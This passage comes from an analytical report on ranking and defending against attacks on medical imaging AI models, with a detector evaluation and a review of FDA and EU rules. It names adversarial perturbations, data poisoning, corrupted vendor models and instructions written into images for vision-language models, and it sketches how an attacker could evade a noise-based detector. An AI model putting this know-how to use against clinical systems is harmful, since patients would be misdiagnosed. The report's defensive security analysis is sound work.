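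- resistance to FGSM, the one-step perturbation attack (35% of the score);
- resistance to membership inference (25%);
- calibration, meaning whether the model's stated probabilities match real frequencies (20%);
- how many small steps it takes to move a patient's data far enough to change the prediction (20%).

The task had six versions, covering two datasets and three types of model. Three AI models attempted each version three times, for a total of 54 runs. A run counted as fully successful if the agent's overall score was within 5 points of the reference answer and each component was within 0.10.

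| AI model | Fully successful runs | Cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, failed mostly because it stopped before writing a report. All three now have stronger successors, so the ability to carry out such an audit is probably no longer the main obstacle.

But the study doesn't show that agents can audit an imaging product. The clinical models used tables of numbers, such as measurements of breast cells or the vital signs of intensive care patients, and the instructions included an outline of each attack. None of the tests covered poisoning, forged tumours or a break-in to the hospital network.

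The score also needs validation. Its weights come from a companion paper by the same author, and no one has independently checked them. One breast cancer model scored 0.004 out of 1 for resistance to FGSM, meaning the attack almost completely defeated it, yet its overall score was 56.84 out of 100. Two other models scored a perfect 1 for FGSM resistance, but the attack relied on a simple surrogate that may have pointed it in the wrong direction. Even if an agent reproduces such a score exactly, the hospital still won't know whether its model is safe.

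### A minimum standard for published rankings

These failures suggest six things that anyone who publishes a ranking should do:

1. **Define the scope.** Name the system, its software versions and the type of attacker, and give a date for the next review.
2. **Publish the scores.** Show what each rater gave each attack, what each number on the scale means, and how the method combines scores and breaks ties.
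3. **Measure agreement.** Use more than four raters, who score separately, and report their agreement on each criterion. Have them score some of the attacks again several months later without seeing their earlier answers.
4. **Show the uncertainty.** Give the range of places that each attack could occupy under other reasonable scores, weights and methods.
5. **Try the attacks.** Test at least the highest-ranked ones on a realistic copy of the system, using only the access that the ranking assumes. Label the rest as untested.
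6. **Make forecasts that could fail.** Write down how likely each type of attack is within a stated period, then publish the results, including the misses.

A ranking that meets only the first four requirements may be consistent, but its authors shouldn't call it validated until it has been checked with attack tests or forecasts that could have proved it wrong.

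## How do defences and regulation change a ranking?

A hospital should rank the attacks twice, once as if it had no defences and once with the defences it has. The first ranking shows which attacks would threaten patients if a defence failed, and the second shows what to spend money on next. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a guidance document for manufacturers seeking authorization, similarly asks them to explain how they scored each risk before and after mitigation, and how much remaining risk they accept.

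### Two attacks, before and after

In the earlier example, a universal perturbation at one hospital's gateway made the pneumonia model miss 150 cases, and a corrupted vendor model missed 9,000 cases across 100 hospitals. Suppose the analyst puts the yearly chance of the gateway attack at 3% and of the vendor attack at 0.04%, both within the ranges guessed earlier. The gateway attack then ranks first, with 4.5 expected missed cases a year compared with 3.6 for the vendor attack.

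The hospital is considering two measures:

- *Image signatures.* The scanner signs every image, and the inference server rejects any image that has changed since. Suppose this stops nine gateway attacks out of ten, which cuts the yearly chance to 0.3%.
- *A monthly test.* The hospital keeps 60 old X-rays of pneumonia that the model has read correctly, and sends them straight to the inference server once a month. A corrupted model that misses one pneumonia in 20 would get all 60 right only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The hospital would probably discover the attack within 30 days instead of 180, and its warning to the vendor would cut the missed cases from 9,000 to 1,500.

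| Expected missed cases per year | No measures | Signatures only | Monthly test only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation at the gateway | 4.5 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Corrupted vendor model | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Once the hospital has signatures, the vendor attack ranks first. The probabilities are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of eight to reverse that order. With both measures in place, the two attacks are too close to rank.

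The hospital's scores from 1 to 4 support the same conclusion. With signatures, an intruder at the gateway also needs the signing key or control of the server that checks the signatures, so the gateway attack's score for ease of access falls from 2 to 1. The vendor attack now ranks above the gateway attack under all three rules, having ranked above it under none of them before the change.

The gateway attack is now low on the list only because the signatures work. If a certificate expired and staff switched off the check to keep scans moving, the risk would immediately return to its old level. Whenever a measure lowers an attack's rank, the hospital should therefore record that measure next to the attack.

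### What each measure changes

| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted and authenticated DICOM | Raises the access needed | Malware on the scanner or the PACS itself |
| Network separation | Raises the access needed | Insiders, and devices hidden inside the protected zone |
| Image signatures | Raise the access needed | Changes made before the scanner signs |
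| Checks on the origin of training data | Raise the access needed for poisoning | Bad data from a trusted source |
| Checks on model files | Raise the access needed to swap a model | A model that was corrupt when the vendor released it |
| Adversarial training | Lowers the success rate | Attacks unlike those used in training |
| Input detectors | Lower the success rate and speed up discovery | Attackers who plan for the detector |
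| A clinician's independent reading | Reduces the harm | Faked and erased findings |

DICOM's encryption and identity checks are optional, so the first measure is mostly to switch them on. Each computer then has to prove its identity with a certificate, so a stranger on the network can't simply send an altered scan to the archive. Staff should test the connection as well as configure it, because in the hospital that Mirsky's team broke into, a link that should have encrypted the scans sent them unencrypted.

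Encryption protects a scan only while it is being sent between computers. A digital signature stays with the image, so it can also expose a change made months later in the archive. The scanner calculates a short fingerprint of the pixels and encodes it with a secret key, and any other computer can check the result with the matching public key. But legitimate software also changes images, for example by compressing them. Each program that does so must sign the new version, and an attacker could steal that program's key.

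None of these three measures stops people who submit their own images. A dishonest dermatologist's photograph would carry a valid signature, and so would a scan from an outside clinic with an instruction written on it.

Checks on model files have a similar limit. A hospital can compare the fingerprint of a downloaded network with the one its publisher lists. A match proves that nobody changed the file on the way, but it does not show what the publisher put in it.

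Adversarial training and detectors make attacks fail more often but don't limit the attacker's access. The hospital's 1-to-4 scores don't account for this effect, so it should be included in the estimate of patients affected, as a lower value of p, the share of targeted patients whose disease the model misses. The gains so far are uneven. Against Pal and colleagues' diffusion attack, adversarial training recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy.

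A radiologist who reads the X-ray before seeing the model's answer limits the harm from a perturbation but gives little protection against a forged scan.

### A detector for radiological images

The most detailed recent test of a defence for radiology comes from Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*. Their detector, published in October 2026, needs no training. It adds random noise to an image, with a standard deviation of 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and checks how far the model's answer moves. It repeats this eight times and takes the median. If the answer has moved further than a threshold θ, it flags the image as attacked:

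θ = 2 · std(t)

Here t stands for the shifts that the same noise causes in clean images, and std is their standard deviation.

The researchers trained three networks on each of three public collections and attacked them with four methods, including FGSM and PGD. These are the average results, with false alarms on clean images in brackets:

| Network | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
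| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% (2.5%) | 97.9% (2.2%) | 93.0% (4.3%) |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% (3.7%) | 98.1% (1.8%) | 93.7% (4.4%) |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2% (4.0%) | 94.1% (2.2%) | 89.0% (2.3%) |

Overall, the detector caught 94.8% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the clean ones. The 99.8% in the paper's abstract comes from the best single combination of network, collection and attack.

These averages leave out attacks that failed to change the model's answer. When the researchers included them for one chest X-ray model, along with images the model had misread from the start, detection fell to 86.1%. Failed attacks do no harm, so failing to detect them matters less.

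A more serious problem is that the attacks were easy to undo. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's explanation for the detector's success, that the noise was stronger than the perturbation, can't be complete. In the simple model from the earlier worked example, with one fixed weight per pixel, the same noise would typically move the attacked X-ray's score by only about 0.07. The probability of pneumonia would stay near 61%, and the detector would miss the attack. Real networks are less regular. The researchers also stopped each attack as soon as the model's answer flipped, which leaves the image just across the border between two diagnoses, where a small change can flip the answer back. An attacker who continued until the model gave the wrong diagnosis a high probability would probably be harder to catch.

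The attackers in these tests had full access to the model but took no account of the detector. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska say nobody could design an attack to evade it, because noise destroys information, but they didn't try to design one. One obvious approach would be to calculate the gradient on many noisy copies of the image and keep the changes that work on all of them. People who make adversarial patches already do something similar, using different positions and angles instead of noise. The researchers accept that the detector would be weaker against patches, which they expect a radiologist to see.

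Until someone runs that test, an analyst should use the 94.8% figure only for attackers who don't know about the detector. The method is now public, so a careful attacker may well know about it.

A detector that attackers could evade might still be useful against careless ones, depending on how many images they alter. A hospital that reads 200 chest X-rays a day would get about six false alarms. If an intruder at the gateway altered every X-ray, and the detector worked as well on universal perturbations as on the attacks in the study, there would be about 190 alarms. The hospital would notice that day, and the attack would reach five patients instead of 150. If the intruder altered one X-ray a day, the extra alarm would not stand out from the usual six, and staff used to false alarms might dismiss it.

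### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance, dated 3 February 2026, is mostly advice, but it also explains a legal duty. Since March 2023, anyone who seeks authorization for a "cyber device" has had to submit security information, including a list of the software components. Many imaging models probably count as cyber devices, which are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet, and have features that an attacker might exploit.

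The FDA's guidance recommends a threat model for the whole system around the device, including hospital networks and update servers. The model should also cover risks from suppliers and maintenance, and list the assumptions behind it. For example, the FDA recommends assuming that an adversary already controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay the data on it.

That assumption would change the ranking. The hospital in the example scored the gateway attack 2 for ease of access, because an intruder first has to get in. A manufacturer that follows the FDA's advice assumes the intruder is already inside, so it should rank that attack higher than the hospital does. If the hospital copied the manufacturer's ranking, it would therefore fail to account for its own firewall.

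The agency also rejects the usual definition of likelihood because, it says, nobody can calculate the probability of a cyber incident from past data or models. It tells manufacturers to judge exploitability instead, meaning how readily someone could take advantage of a weakness. Exploitability roughly combines the access an attack requires with whether the attack has been demonstrated before. Using it avoids invented percentages such as the 3% and 0.04% above, but it can't show whether a rare attack on 100 hospitals matters more than a common attack on one.

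Exploitability also changes with time. If a hired tester can exploit a weakness, the FDA expects that real attackers will find it easier to exploit as the device ages. The manufacturer should either assume the worst case from the start or justify a lower rating for the device's whole life. Under the FDA's guidance, manufacturers should design out any weakness listed in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

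The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers attacks on models more specifically, but it is still a draft, marked "Not for implementation". According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the draft lists seven risks for makers of cyber devices to address: data poisoning, model inversion (working out details of the training data from the model) or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. Some of these can happen without an attacker, but the bias risk in the draft includes deliberate manipulation of the training data, according to another law firm's summary, Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*.

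In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reported in October that finishing this draft was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. News searches up to early December found no final version. The FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which could eventually cover instructions written in images. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for views on how to assess their risks.

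Manufacturers who want a method now can consult AAMI CR515, a 2025 document from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US standards body. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes it as detailed guidance on threat modelling for medical devices that use machine learning.

### What Europe asks for

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It requires manufacturers to follow the state of the art in software development, including information security, and to specify the protection their product needs against unauthorized access. These duties are general, much like those the FDA imposes.

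Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their outputs or performance. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act so that the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, start earlier, on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

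Device makers had hoped to escape the high-risk rules altogether and meet the AI requirements through the existing device rules alone. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption in the May negotiations and medical devices did not. A pending revision of the device rules could still change this, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

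The postponement also reflects a lack of standards for how manufacturers can comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and the others for high-risk AI are unfinished. Manufacturers therefore currently have no official test to show that a model resists perturbations well enough for Article 15.

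### What professional bodies put first

In 2025, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) published joint cybersecurity guidelines for radiology staff and the people who run the PACS. Four of the guidelines' authors presented them at SIIM's 2026 meeting. Healthcare in Europe reports that the speakers put most emphasis on layers of physical, technical and administrative safeguards, which they said depend on one another. They called people the weakest part of the defence because a clever email can trick them and they may ignore the rules, so regular training is essential.

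Their account treats AI as an additional threat. Reza Forghani, one of the authors, warned that AI tools can add or remove features in an image and distract radiologists from the right diagnosis. His warning is more about how AI may affect radiologists' work than about attacks on the AI itself, but some of the general advice would also help protect models from attack. For example, he said that hospitals should never load discs or USB drives directly into their systems without a careful check, and a disc from an outside clinic is one way for a written instruction to reach a vision-language model.

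The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of healthcare companies and providers that advises the US government, deals with models directly in an older document, *Health Industry Cybersecurity* (2023). The document discusses nine concerns about AI. The first is that organizations don't say clearly what performance they expect. The eighth is data poisoning, and the ninth covers inversion, inference and model extraction.

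That first concern also affects security. The council points out that a hospital may struggle to recognize a compromised model if nobody has defined and tested how well it should perform. The monthly test in the example works only because the hospital knows the right answers in advance. The paper also quotes Stanford researchers who say that some weaknesses of machine learning have no known fix, and that the safest choice is sometimes not to use AI.

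### Does anyone have to rank attacks on models?

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Attacks on models | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, with a legal duty for cyber devices | Covered by general rules on threats | Risk scores before and after mitigation |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Named | That submissions address them |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Covered by general security duties | State-of-the-art security |
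| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to devices from August 2028 | Named | Measures where appropriate |
| ACR and SIIM guidelines | Voluntary | AI presented as an added threat | Layered safeguards and training |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council paper | Voluntary, from 2023 | Named | Suggested actions for each concern |

The documents that name attacks on models call for manufacturers to address those attacks but not to rank them, while the one that calls for risk scores covers device security in general. A manufacturer could follow the FDA's advice on scoring with a list that treats all image tampering as one threat, which would leave the same gap as TLDR's list.

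The two FDA documents would come close to requiring a ranking if the agency finalized the draft with its current list of threats. Manufacturers would have to address poisoning and evasion in their submissions, and the FDA already asks them, in its cybersecurity guidance, to score the risks in their threat models. Sorting those scores would rank the threats. Before buying a model, a hospital can already ask the vendor for its scores for each kind of attack, with and without the protective measures, and ask whether the attackers in any test knew about the defence.
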